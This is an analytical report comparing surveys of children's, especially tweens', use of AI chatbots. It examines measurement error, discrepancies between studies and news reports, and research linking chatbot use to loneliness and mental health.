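In the June survey, only 35% of all the children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and the figure was just 37% among those who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works. Children's ratings of their own knowledge therefore barely predicted whether they would answer this question correctly. The tween figure should be more reliable than those ratings, because remembering whether you have ever used ChatGPT is much easier than judging how well you understand it. Still, the result is a reason not to take every answer at face value.

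Children need little recall to answer whether they have ever used a chatbot. A child who tried one once, two years ago, may still have forgotten, which would make the figure slightly too low. Others who have never used one may say "yes" because their friends all use ChatGPT or because they watched an older brother use it. If the true share of tweens who have used a chatbot is 50%, and 10% of users wrongly answer "no" while 10% of non-users wrongly answer "yes", the survey result will still be 50% because the errors cancel out.

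At a single age, these random mistakes would not cancel out. With the same error rates, a true share of 36% at age 9 would be measured as about 39%, and a true share of 73% at age 13 as about 68%. The mistakes make the ages look more alike than they are, so the real rise with age could be steeper than the published one. If 9-year-olds make more mistakes than 13-year-olds, as seems likely, the size of the effect will vary by age.

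Children find it much harder to report how long they used a chatbot than whether they used one. They have to remember several short sessions, guess the length of each and add them up, and many will choose a round number. EconoTimes reported a median of one hour for tweens, which may partly reflect this rounding. It said the hour was for the day of the survey, while the Youth AI Safety Institute said it was for the day before. The Institute's version is more likely to be right, because a child who answers at lunchtime cannot report on the whole day.

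Device logs would measure time spent with chatbots more accurately, but a log from a child's tablet would miss a conversation on a friend's phone, and a log from a shared family tablet might count an older sister's chatbot use as her brother's.

Children also have to decide what counts as a chatbot. Even after seeing the June census's examples of AI, a child may not recognise the helper inside a school app as one, which would make the figure for chatbot use too low. Counting the AI summary at the top of a Google search would make it too high. The second mistake could matter more, because more children in the June census had used such summaries (75%) than chatbots (67%).

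The October figures leave some doubt about this too. EconoTimes described free-time AI use and chatbot use as separate measures but reported 49% of tweens for both. Perhaps nearly every tween who uses AI for fun uses a chatbot, or perhaps both figures come from the same question. If they do, and the question used the word "AI" broadly, some of the 49% may never have talked with a chatbot.

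## What the March survey found about the uses of AI

In the June census, for which SSRS surveyed children in March 2026, 81% of tweens had used some kind of AI and 58% had used a chatbot. In the October census, 49% had used a chatbot or companion. The 58% and 49% figures both count every child who had ever used one, so the drop does not mean that tweens stopped using chatbots.

### Why the two surveys differ

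The 81% is the easier figure to explain because it covers any use of AI. After giving its broad definition of AI, SSRS asked how often children "use or interact with any type of AI". A 9-year-old who searched Google for a dinosaur and read the summary above the results could be counted. Common Sense Media reported that 67% of tweens had used such summaries, more than had used a chatbot. Smaller shares had used image or video generators (36%), AI learning tools (31%) and writing assistants (18%). At least 23% of tweens had used AI but never a chatbot. The 81% includes both groups that the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi distinguishes in *New data*: children who go to ChatGPT on purpose and those who meet AI inside something they already use, such as a search engine.

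The 58% is harder to explain because that question covered only chatbots. SSRS asked whether the children had ever used one and gave ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and Copilot as examples.

A chart in the June report is mislabelled. Its chatbot figures must be shares of all children, although the caption says they are shares of children who use AI. The survey's 823 chatbot users are 80% of its 1,032 AI users, but the published figure for all ages is 67%. If the caption were right, 47% of all tweens would have used a chatbot (58% of the 81% who use AI), and the two censuses would agree. Because the caption is wrong, the gap between them remains unexplained.

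Chance could account for part of the 9-point gap, which only just exceeds its estimated margin of error of about 8 points. The gap is slightly harder to explain because the October question covered AI companions as well as chatbots. Including companions can only have raised the October figure, though probably not by much, since few children would have used a companion app without ever trying ChatGPT or something like it.

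The best remaining explanation is that Common Sense Media asked about free time in the October census. A child who had used ChatGPT only for a class project would count in March but might not in October. Common Sense Media also separates schoolwork from free time in its survey of teens and schoolwork, where the questionnaire covers AI for school, "not for entertainment or free time". The organization counted homework done outside the classroom as schoolwork.

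For this to explain the whole gap, about one in six tween chatbot users would have to use chatbots only for school. That share is possible but rather high. In March, 9% of tween AI users, or about 7% of all tweens, had never used AI for fun, and some of them had probably never used a chatbot at all. Other children may use an image generator for fun but ChatGPT only for homework, and the October count of chatbot users would exclude them too.

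The teen figures don't fit this explanation well. Teens use AI for schoolwork more than tweens do, so a question about free time should have lowered their figure too, but it rose. In March, 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds used chatbots, or about 73% of all teens. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute put teens' free-time AI use at 77%. That 4-point rise could easily be chance. But the tween figure fell by 9 points, and the 13-point gap between the two changes has an estimated margin of error of about 10 points, so something probably lowered the younger children's figure in particular.

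Light use may be the reason. A 9-year-old who has used a chatbot only twice, both times in class, has no free-time use to report, while a 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework every week has probably also asked it something out of curiosity in their free time. The March survey may also have helped younger children remember using AI by defining it and naming six chatbots. Researchers could measure the effect of the wording by giving each version of the question to a random half of one sample.

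For now, the March figure is the better estimate of how many tweens have ever used a chatbot for any purpose, and the October figure is the better estimate of how many have used one in their own time.

The surveys differ even more on regular use. In March, 44% of tweens used AI at least weekly, including 17% who used it daily. In October, 26% used it at least weekly. Search summaries probably explain much of this difference, because a child who searches Google sees them without choosing to use AI.

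### What tweens use AI for

SSRS asked the children who used AI how often they used it for each of seven purposes. About 490 of these children were tweens, so the tween percentages have margins of error of up to about 6 points. The table also shows each tween percentage as a share of all tweens, calculated by multiplying it by 81%.

| Had ever used AI for | Tween AI users | All tweens (calculated) | AI users aged 13 to 15 | AI users aged 16 and 17 |
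|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment or fun | 91% | 74% | 84% | 91% |
| Schoolwork or homework | 74% | 60% | 91% | 94% |
| Making images, videos, stories, music or apps | 74% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Information or advice about health or the body | 42% | 34% | 60% | 75% |
| Advice on decisions about the future | 36% | 29% | 54% | 64% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35% | 28% | 40% | 50% |
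| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 23% | 39% | 48% |

These figures cover all kinds of AI, so a tween who looked up a rash on Google and read the AI summary could count as having used AI for health. They also include children who used AI for a given purpose only once.

Fun was the most common use among tweens, while schoolwork was the most common among teens. Nine in ten tween AI users had used it for entertainment, and one child in the survey named "making creatures" as a favourite use. This counts against Supreet Mann's suggestion, made about the October results, that children don't enjoy AI much because they treat it as a tool. Tweens may just find it mildly amusing. Among teens, boys (94%) were more likely than girls (80%) to have used AI for fun, but tween boys and girls hardly differed.

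Making things was the only one of the seven uses that did not change much with age. All the personal uses rose steeply. Among AI users, 16-year-olds were nearly twice as likely as tweens to have asked about health or a decision about the future.

Regular use is much less common than the table suggests. Among tween AI users, 39% used AI for schoolwork at least weekly and 12% did so daily. Common Sense Media published how often children used AI for personal problems only for all ages together. Of all AI users surveyed, 37% had discussed their feelings with AI, but 13% did so at least weekly. If tweens follow the same pattern, about one in ten tween AI users discusses their feelings with AI every week.

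Children who find school hard use AI for schoolwork more often. Of those who struggled to stay focused on assignments, 56% used it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the others. The gaps were similar for children who found it hard to learn maths (55% against 46%) or to write essays (53% against 46%). These results are for all ages surveyed. Nesi, who advised on the June report, worries that AI makes such difficulties worse by offering a shortcut to children who are already behind. The results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that children who need more help look for more of it.

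When SSRS asked which AI they used most, 40% of all the children named ChatGPT, more than any other tool, and 24% named one of Google's AI products. Children typed their own answers, and few seem to have thought of search summaries as something they "use", even though 75% had used one.

### Devices at home and at school

Of the tweens who used AI, 64% used it on their own phone, computer or tablet, 47% on a school device and 37% on a shared family device. Children could choose more than one answer. Use on a personal device rose to 83% at ages 13 to 15 and 94% at ages 16 and 17.

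More than a third of tween AI users reported no use on a device of their own. Parents have little say over what a school installs on its laptops, and one child told SSRS that adults "don't know that I use it in school often". But school use may be supervised. The survey did not distinguish between a maths program that a teacher chose and a chatbot that a pupil opened on their own during a lesson.

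### Whom children ask first

Besides asking what children had tried AI for, SSRS asked all of them, including those who had never used it, whom they would turn to first for help with four kinds of question. The choices were a trusted adult, a friend, an AI chatbot, someone else or no one.

Chatbots were a more common first choice for schoolwork than for any other topic. For help with schoolwork, 14% of tweens, 25% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds would go to a chatbot first. For questions about health or the body, 9% of tweens would. About a third of tweens had asked AI about health, so most of those who ask it seem to try another source first.

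For personal problems, 56% of children of all ages would turn first to an adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. The share who would turn first to a chatbot for advice about the future is also 5%. Answers differ greatly with how much a child uses AI. For a health question, 27% of daily users would go to a chatbot before any person, compared with 12% of all children.

These answers to a hypothetical question may understate chatbots' popularity. A child may say "a trusted adult" because it sounds like the right answer, especially with a parent in the room. A child might also intend to ask a parent an embarrassing question about puberty, then type it into ChatGPT instead.

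Of the children of all ages who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. The survey had no question about how serious the problems were, and a minor one, such as a complaint about an unfair referee, would not call for a referral, so this share could be too low or about right.

### Talks with parents and teachers

Just over half of tweens (53%) said a parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely, compared with 57% of teens. Across all ages, 59% of children who used AI said they had had such a talk, compared with 36% of those who did not. Parents may start the conversation when they notice their child using ChatGPT, or children may feel free to try it after the conversation. Some parents of non-users may also see no need for a talk yet.

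Tweens heard less from their schools than teens did:

| School or teacher had talked this school year about | Ages 9 to 12 | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pupils may and may not use AI for in schoolwork | 61% | 86% | 78% |
| How to use AI safely | 48% | 60% | 64% |
| How to tell whether information from AI is accurate | 42% | 58% | 58% |

In every age group, more children had heard about the rules for schoolwork than about safety or accuracy. Schools have a reason to begin with the rules, since they already deal with cheating.

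In its June press release, Common Sense Media (2026) stressed that more than four in ten children had never talked with a parent about AI safety. The exact figure is 44%, which is also the share who had not heard about AI safety from their school. Nesi combined the two figures and wrote that 44% of children had never had such a conversation with "a parent or teacher". The share who had heard from neither must be smaller than 44% unless the same children missed both. If the two were unrelated, it would be about 19%.

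Children may also forget these talks or not recognise them. A parent who said "don't tell it your name" while making dinner might count that as a safety talk when the child does not.

### Unsuitable content

Common Sense Media reported that 16% of tweens who used chatbots (about 9% of all tweens) had been shown something they felt "wasn't OK" or was not meant for someone their age. The figure was 13% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 21% among 16- and 17-year-olds. The tween percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the survey does not show whether the experience is more or less common among tweens than among young teens.

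The question counted anything that bothered the child, whether a swear word, a frightening story or a sexual message, and the survey did not record which it was. It did not count unsuitable content that a tween saw and thought nothing of. Older teens may have the highest figure just because they use chatbots more and so have had more chances to see something bad.

Only a third of the affected children, of all ages, had told a trusted adult the last time it happened, and 53% had not. About 140 children answered this question, so the true share who told an adult could be from roughly a quarter to over 40%. Even at the top of that range, most parents would not hear about these incidents from their children.

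### The dependency count

Common Sense Media looked for signs of dependency on AI with three questions, which it put to children who used AI. An answer counted as a sign if the child:

- said it would be "very hard" or "somewhat hard" to stop using AI for a month
- agreed that it was difficult to start or finish homework without AI
- agreed that "sometimes I feel that AI understands me better than most people do"

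Among tween AI users, 25% gave at least one such answer, with 14% giving one, 7% giving two and 4% giving all three. That 25% is about 20% of all tweens. The share giving at least one was 28% at ages 13 to 15 and 36% at ages 16 and 17.

The total is descriptive, not a clinical measure; Common Sense Media said that it added up the answers "for descriptive purposes". Common Sense Media did not ask about loss of control, such as failed attempts to cut down, or about harm to sleep, schoolwork or friendships, as questionnaires for addiction or compulsive use normally do. It also did not compare the scores with clinicians' assessments, which is how researchers normally decide how high a score is a cause for concern.

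A child's answer to each question can also have a harmless explanation. Many adults would find it "somewhat hard" to go a month without a search engine, because it is useful. A child who has trouble starting homework may have the same trouble with AI as without it. The third question is about feeling understood, and a child's answer may reflect the people in their life more than a need for AI. Among children who had a hard time making friends, 22% agreed, compared with 8% of those who found it easy.

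Among children who used AI less than once a month, 10% still gave at least one answer that counted as a sign of dependency. Children who use AI so rarely can't depend on it much, so this is the clearest evidence that the count picks up more than dependency.

However, the count rises steeply with use, to 52% among daily users, the group Zimmermann emphasised. Dependency would produce that pattern, but so would usefulness, since people use a tool daily when they would miss it. Daily users were also less likely to say they usually try to answer a question themselves before using AI (65%, against 77% of all AI users), which is a better sign of a problem. Common Sense Media left that question out of the count.

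The 4% of tween AI users who gave all three answers are the most likely to have a real difficulty. The sample includes only about 20 of these children, too few to say anything reliable about who they are.

### What children believe about AI's accuracy

SSRS gave children of all ages three statements and asked whether each was true or false. Forty-two percent believed that AI can tell true things from false ones, 35% said it cannot, and 23% did not know. AI is responsible for what it says, according to 40%, while 32% said it is not and 28% did not know. They did better on privacy, with 71% saying that chatbots might use what people tell them to improve the AI, although only 24% were sure.

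The first of these results is less alarming than it looks. Common Sense Media marked "true" as wrong, but chatbots now catch many false statements, so a child who has seen one correct a mistake has some reason to answer "probably true". A 10-year-old needs to know that a chatbot can also state something false with complete confidence, and the survey did not test whether children know that. The statement about responsibility is also ambiguous, since some children may have taken it to mean only that the words come from the AI.

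Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew "a lot" about how AI works (25% against 15%) but no more likely to get the statements right. Children were less confident about how AI would affect their lives over the next few years than in their answers about accuracy. While 52% expected good and bad effects equally, 26% expected mostly good effects and 14% mostly bad.

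## Other surveys of children, parents and students

In the October census, 49% of tweens had ever used a chatbot or companion. In the June census, 58% had ever used a chatbot, not counting companions. Other organisations have published figures from 7% to 90% for overlapping ages. Much of this spread depends on whether the respondents were students reached through a school, children at home, or parents answering for a child.

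### Students reached through schools

The highest figure comes from the JED Foundation, which surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. NPR reported that the students were aged 9 to 17 and that 90% had used an AI chatbot. The students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's own mental health and suicide prevention programs, according to a July preview of the results (The Jed Foundation, 2026).

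These schools are not a random sample of American schools. A school may have joined because its students were struggling, or because it had the staff and money to take part. Either reason could be associated with more or less chatbot use, so the direction of any error is unclear.

The large number of students also gives less precision than it seems to. Students at one school share teachers, rules and friends, so their answers resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect that depends on the average number of students per school or district (m) and on how alike those students are (ρ, from 0 to 1):

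design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is about 262. If ρ were 0.05, a modest value, the design effect would be about 14, and the 5,500 students would give about as much precision as 390 chosen independently. The margin of error for a result of 90% would then be about 3 points, still far too small for chance to explain the gap between JED's 90% and the censuses' 65% and 67% for all ages.

Age explains part of the gap. American middle schools usually start at about age 11, so the JED survey probably included few 9- and 10-year-olds, who use chatbots least. If the October census had covered only ages 11 to 17, its overall figure would have been about 72% instead of 65%. Use at school explains little, because the June census counted it and still found only 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds, the highest for any age group. Students may also answer more freely through a school than at home with a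 parent nearby.

JED's 90% figure for chatbot use is hard to reconcile with its July report that four in five students had used "some type of AI", because chatbots are a type of AI. The 90% may be a share of AI users, which would make it 72% of all students, the same as the age-adjusted figure from the October census. That is a guess, and JED may instead have changed its definition or dropped incomplete answers between July and October.

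JED found that high school students were more likely than middle school students to use AI, so its overall figure would be too high for tweens even if the schools were typical.

### Children and teens who answered for themselves

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teens, reached through their parents, between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Of these teens, 64% said they use chatbots and about three in ten said they use them daily, according to HispanicAd's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), a repost of Pew's summary. Pew published these results in December 2025 and used the same survey for its February 2026 report, so the two reports are not independent evidence. The sample represents only teens who live with their parents, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

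Pew's 64% is 13 points below the October census's figure for teens, and the margin of error for that difference is only about 5 points. Pew's survey took place about seven months earlier, and some teens will have started using chatbots in that time. Pew also reported how many teens "use" chatbots, while the October figure includes those who tried one and stopped.

In the February report, McClain, Anderson and colleagues found that 57% of teens had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun or entertainment. About four in ten had used them to summarise articles, books or videos, and a similar share to make or edit images or videos. By the following spring, 77% of teens had used AI in their free time, much higher than the 47%, probably because free-time use includes more than fun. Tweens' free-time use may also include more than fun, so the 49% doesn't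 measure how many play with chatbots for fun.

Thorn, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, surveyed more than 1,000 young people aged 9 to 17 in 2025 and got a result much closer to those of the censuses. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, an *Education Week* article, reported that 67% had used an AI chatbot or companion. The article has no separate figure for tweens, but the overall figure allows a rough estimate. If 73% to 77% of the teens in the survey had used one, as in the two censuses, and each year of age counted equally, the figure for tweens would be about 55% to 60%.

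### The 72% figure for AI companions

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (July 2025) reported that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used AI companions at least once, and that over half used them at least a few times a month. The 72% covers only companions, while the 49% for tweens covers chatbots and companions together, so the two figures don't show that companion use jumps at 13. The comparable figure for teens is 77%, from the October census.

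The 72% also probably overstates how many teens treat a chatbot as a friend. A few months later, Pew found that only 64% used chatbots of any kind, including Character.AI. Some of that gap could again be because the companion survey counted teens who "have used" companions, while Pew counted those who "use" chatbots. But many teens in the companion survey had probably used ordinary chatbots, or had tried a companion without wanting company. Only about one in three teens had used companions for social interaction or relationships, which included role-playing and conversation practice as well as friendship and romance.

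Figures are much lower in surveys with narrower questions. More than one in ten students in the JED survey talked to AI for companionship, and 12% of teens in Pew's survey had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. None of these results is for tweens alone.

### What parents report

Parents report far less chatbot use than children do. From 13 to 26 May 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,054 parents of children aged 12 and under. Parents with more than one child in that range answered about one chosen at random. In Pew's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, 3% of parents of children aged 5 to 7 said that, as far as they knew, their child ever uses AI chatbots, as did 7% of those with children aged 8 to 10 and 15% of those with children aged 11 or 12. That works out to about 11% for ages 9 to 12, less than a quarter of the share that children reported in the October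 census.

Sample quality is unlikely to explain the difference between the Pew and census results. Pew used the SSRS Opinion Panel, which also supplied the families for the June census, and its own panel, which recruits in a similar way. More plausible explanations are that Pew asked a year earlier, that its question had a narrower meaning, or that parents do not know what their children do.

The year between the surveys cannot account for most of the gap. The 13-year-olds in the October census answered in late April and early May 2026, so nearly all of them were 12 when Pew surveyed parents. Parents reported 15% use among 11- and 12-year-olds, and a year later 73% of the 13-year-olds said they had used a chatbot. If both figures were right, almost six in ten children of that age would have first tried one within 12 months. Other surveys do not show growth that large. Thorn had already found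 67% use among 9- to 17-year-olds in 2025, about the same as the censuses found a year later.

The wording of the question probably matters more. A parent may not say that a child "ever uses" chatbots if the child tried one twice at a friend's house. But this explains at most the gap between the 49% of tweens who had ever used AI in their free time and the 26% who used it weekly. The 11% reported by parents is still less than half of the weekly figure.

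Parents' lack of knowledge probably explains much of the rest. Pew let parents answer that they were not sure or did not know what AI chatbots were (McClain, Sidoti and colleagues, 2025, *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*), and those answers do not count as use. Many tweens also use AI on school devices, which parents rarely see. Parents' embarrassment about letting children break age limits seems a weaker explanation, because 37% of parents in the Pew survey said their 11- or 12-year-old used TikTok, which also has a minimum age of 13. A parent is more likely to notice TikTok on a child's phone than a chatbot in a browser tab.

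Parents can also report high figures when a question covers more than chatbots. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reported that one in three children used AI for learning, based on Common Sense Media's poll of 1,578 parents about children aged 8 and younger. That is several times Pew's figure for chatbots at similar ages. Some parents may have been thinking of learning apps or voice assistants. In Pew's survey, 36% of parents with a child aged 5 to 7 said the child used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa.

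Researchers could measure parents' knowledge directly by asking a parent and child from the same family about the child's use. SSRS already had both in the June census, so it would only need to ask the parent one more question.

### British surveys and device records

*Children's Online Experiences* (2026), by the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, Ofcom, reported that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds and 66% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had used AI for at least one activity. An earlier edition of Ofcom's research found that half of online 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI tools, according to Turner. The British figures are well below the 86% in the June census, although both cover AI of any kind. The census named AI search summaries as an example, which may have prompted more children to say "yes".

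Unlike survey answers, device records aren't distorted by faulty memory or by children telling parents what they want to hear. For Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), families installed tracking software on phones, tablets and computers used by 701 children aged 8 to 14. The software recorded each child's visits to apps and websites for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026.

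| Visited at least once in 28 days | Ages 8 and 9 | Ages 10 to 12 | Ages 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any standalone AI service | 40% | 54% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 16% | 35% | 48% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Character.AI | Under 1% | 2% | 3% |

If 9-year-olds use AI at the same rate as 8- and 9-year-olds combined, about 50% of British 9- to 12-year-olds visited an AI service over four weeks, and about 30% visited ChatGPT. The 50% is close to the American 49% partly by coincidence, because the British figure covers four weeks instead of a child's whole life and includes services that are not chatbots.

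Ofcom also included any visit longer than one second, so a child who opened ChatGPT by accident or got no further than the login page was counted. A quarter of ChatGPT's visitors aged 8 to 14 spent less than a minute there in the whole month. Leaving out the same share of visitors aged 9 to 12 would lower their ChatGPT figure from 30% to about 23%.

Other limits make the figures too low. Most families put the software on only one device. The software could not track Chromebooks or Amazon Fire tablets, and the study left out devices that children use only at school. The study also missed AI inside other products, such as Snapchat's My AI and Google's search summaries. Families who agree to tracking may not be typical, and children may behave differently when they know they are being tracked.

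The records raise doubts about American children's reports that they spend an hour on AI on days when they use it. British children who visited ChatGPT spent an average of 1 hour 3 minutes there in a month, across 45 visits. The quarter who used it most averaged 3 hours 54 minutes, or about 8 minutes a day. American children may use chatbots for longer, and their October figure covers every AI tool and device. Even so, the many short British visits suggest that children overestimate their time.

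A few children spend hours with companion apps. One 13-year-old girl used PolyBuzz, an app for chatting with AI characters, for 1 hour 38 minutes one Monday, opening it 32 times. Only 4% of 13- and 14-year-olds visited PolyBuzz during the month they were tracked.

### A range for tweens

The table lists the main results from outside the two censuses.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Ages | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
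|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JED students, via NPR | October 2025 to April 2026 | 9 to 17 | Students, through schools | Had used an AI chatbot | 90% |
| Thorn, via Vilcarino | 2025 | 9 to 17 | Young people | Had used a chatbot or companion | 67% |
| Pew teens, via HispanicAd | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 13 to 17 | Teens, through parents | Use chatbots | 64% |
| Companion survey, Common Sense Media | Published July 2025 | 13 to 17 | Teens | Had used AI companions at least once | 72% |
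| Pew parents, Pew Research Center | 13 to 26 May 2025 | 8 to 10 | Parents | Child ever uses chatbots, as far as they know | 7% |
| Pew parents, Pew Research Center | 13 to 26 May 2025 | 11 to 12 | Parents | Child ever uses chatbots, as far as they know | 15% |
| UK survey, Ofcom | Published May 2026 | 8 to 17 | Children | Had used AI for at least one activity | 56% |
| UK devices, Ofcom | October 2025 to March 2026 | 10 to 12 | Tracking software | Visited ChatGPT within 28 days | 35% |

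Together with the censuses, these results support a range of roughly 45% to 60% for American tweens who have ever used a chatbot. Only the censuses measured this group directly, and the range covers most of the values within their margins of error. The upper half of the range fits use for any purpose, including school, and the lower half fits use in free time. Thorn's overall result is consistent with the range.

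The JED result is a reason to suspect that the true figure is near the top of the range, since children may admit less at home. The parents' figures are weak evidence for a lower one, because they depend on what parents have noticed. The British records cannot establish how many American children use chatbots, but they do show that underage use is real.

The share of tweens who use a chatbot regularly is less certain. About a quarter of American tweens used AI weekly in their free time, and about 30% of British children the same age opened ChatGPT in one month. A quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate.

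### How news reports changed the figures

NPR reported in its headline on the October census that nearly two out of three teens and tweens "use" AI chatbots. That figure, 65%, includes everyone who has ever used AI in their free time. Combining the census's weekly figures for tweens and teens gives about 38%, so a reader who takes "use" to mean a regular habit would overestimate regular use by more than two-thirds.

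The story also attributed the figure "nearly two-thirds" to both the Common Sense Media and JED surveys. In JED's survey, that was the share who used chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or in difficult moments, not the share who used them for any purpose.

The summary of a related radio story, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026), went further and said that four out of five teens "are using" chatbots for both purposes. That is close to JED's July figure for students who had used any type of AI and to the census's 77% of teens who had used AI in their free time, but neither of those figures measures use for emotional support.

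Reports on Pew's teen survey made the opposite change. Pew found that 64% of teens say they use chatbots, but iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025) said that 64% "have used" them, which makes the result look directly comparable with the censuses. iHeart gave the share who use them daily as 28%. Engadget's headline called it "nearly one-third", though it is closer to a quarter.

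Some errors involve applying a percentage to the wrong group. Vilcarino wrote that 78% of minors had used ChatGPT, but the same article reported that only 67% had used any chatbot or companion. The 78% is probably a share of chatbot users, in which case about 52% of all the young people surveyed had used ChatGPT.

Some publishers also describe their own results inconsistently. The Youth AI Safety Institute wrote that 36% of 9-year-olds "use" AI and, in the next sentence, that 73% of 13-year-olds "have used" chatbots. In its full report, Ofcom said that 11% of children who had used AI had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Ofcom's summary from the same day, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), gave the 11% as a share of all 8- to 17-year-olds. If the full report is right, about 6% of all children in that age group had used AI this way.

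## Studies of wellbeing and learning

Having used a chatbot is neither a harm nor a benefit in itself, and Common Sense Media did not measure effects on wellbeing or learning in the October census. Other researchers have looked for such effects, mostly in teens and adults.

### Loneliness and happiness in the June census

In its June census, Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. These figures combine all ages from 9 to 17 and every kind of AI, including search summaries.

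With the June design effect, the 21-point gap in loneliness between daily users and children who rarely or never used AI has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The differences between daily, weekly and monthly users are within their margins of error, so the survey does not show that loneliness rises steadily with use.

The children also rated their happiness from 0 to 10. Daily AI users averaged 7.9, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. More than 80% of daily users chose 7 or higher.

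Age accounts for some of the 21-point loneliness gap. Tweens use AI less often than teens, and by the census's figures they make up about a third of daily users but more than half of the children who rarely or never use it. If teens were 15 points more likely than tweens to feel lonely, regardless of AI use, the age difference would produce a gap of about 4 points between these two groups, so most of the 21 points would have to come from something else.

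Among AI users, 45% of children who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Of the children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower, 16% would turn to a chatbot first with a personal problem, while only 2% of those who rated it 9 or 10 would.

### Students who turn to AI in distress

The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed middle and high school students and reported poorer mental health among those who used AI for emotional support, advice or companionship, or when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. These students were also lonelier and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. The foundation's July preview did not give the size of these differences.

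Suicidal thoughts can begin years before a child first uses a chatbot. A 15-year-old who first had them at 11 and first used ChatGPT at 14 would strengthen the link between chatbot use and a history of suicidal thoughts, even though ChatGPT could not have caused the earlier thoughts.

JED's mental health results combine all ages, probably including some 11- and 12-year-olds. Middle school students used AI less overall than high school students but were more likely to use it when sad, stressed or lonely. Emotional use may therefore be a larger part of AI use at 12 than at 17.

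A Canadian survey covers more of the tween years because it included fourth graders, who are mostly 9 or 10. Between May 2025 and March 2026, 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 answered anonymous questionnaires at school, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Among those who had, 57.7% met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others.

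Those percentages imply that about 14,000 students had serious emotional problems and roughly 4,900 of them had turned to a chatbot for support. A parent or teacher who watched only for students using AI for emotional support would therefore miss about two-thirds of those with serious problems.

The Ottawa figures also combine all grades, and older students were more likely to use AI for support. The link could be weaker at age 9 if children ask chatbots about quarrels out of curiosity, or stronger if only very unhappy children do.

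Adults show a similar but smaller link. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, reports that daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. A 30% increase in odds is a smaller increase in likelihood. If 20% of other adults were depressed at that level, about 24.5% of daily users would be. The link was stronger among younger users, but it would apply to tweens only if that trend continued well below age 18.

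### Why the link does not show a cause

All of these studies are cross-sectional, which means they measure people once. AI use could make children unhappier, for example by taking time they would have spent with friends. Unhappiness could also come first, because a child with nobody to sit with at lunch has more reason to talk to a chatbot. Or something else could cause both. A child whose parents work late may be lonelier and have more unsupervised time online.

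More than one of these explanations could be true. Keeping a 10-year-old off ChatGPT should help if chatbots make children lonely, but if loneliness comes first, a ban would leave the child just as lonely and take away something the child may find comforting. Common Sense Media acknowledged that its survey could not distinguish between the explanations.

In the Ottawa study, serious emotional problems were 98% more common among students who used AI for support than among those who didn't (57.7% versus 29.2%). The difference shrank to 26% after the researchers adjusted statistically for demographics, loneliness, students' sense of mattering to others and their use of AI for schoolwork, so most of the original link reflected other differences between the students.

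If chatbots make children lonely and loneliness leads to emotional problems, this adjustment hides that part of the harm by comparing equally lonely children. The researchers also could not adjust for causes they did not measure, so even the remaining 26% may not be an effect of AI. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, treats emotional use of AI as a possible sign that a child needs more human support.

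### Studies that follow people over time

Measuring the same people at least twice gives better evidence of which came first. A common method uses two equations:

later AI use = a × earlier AI use + b × earlier distress

later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier AI use

Each equation accounts for a person's starting level. If b is clearly above zero and d is not, distress predicts a rise in AI use, but not the reverse. The opposite result would suggest that AI use comes first.

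*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), describes a study that followed adolescents in China. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Two motives, escaping bad feelings and seeking social connection, mediated the link from symptoms to later dependence. Across the studies they reviewed, Nagata and colleagues found more consistent evidence that symptoms lead to AI use than that AI use worsens symptoms. They warned that very few studies had followed adolescents over time.

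The Chinese study is the best evidence here that distress comes first, but it measured dependence, which is much narrower than having used a chatbot. It also applies more directly to a 12-year-old than to a 9-year-old. The result would hold for American tweens only if they had the same motives for using AI, and many do not, since far more have used it for fun than to discuss their feelings.

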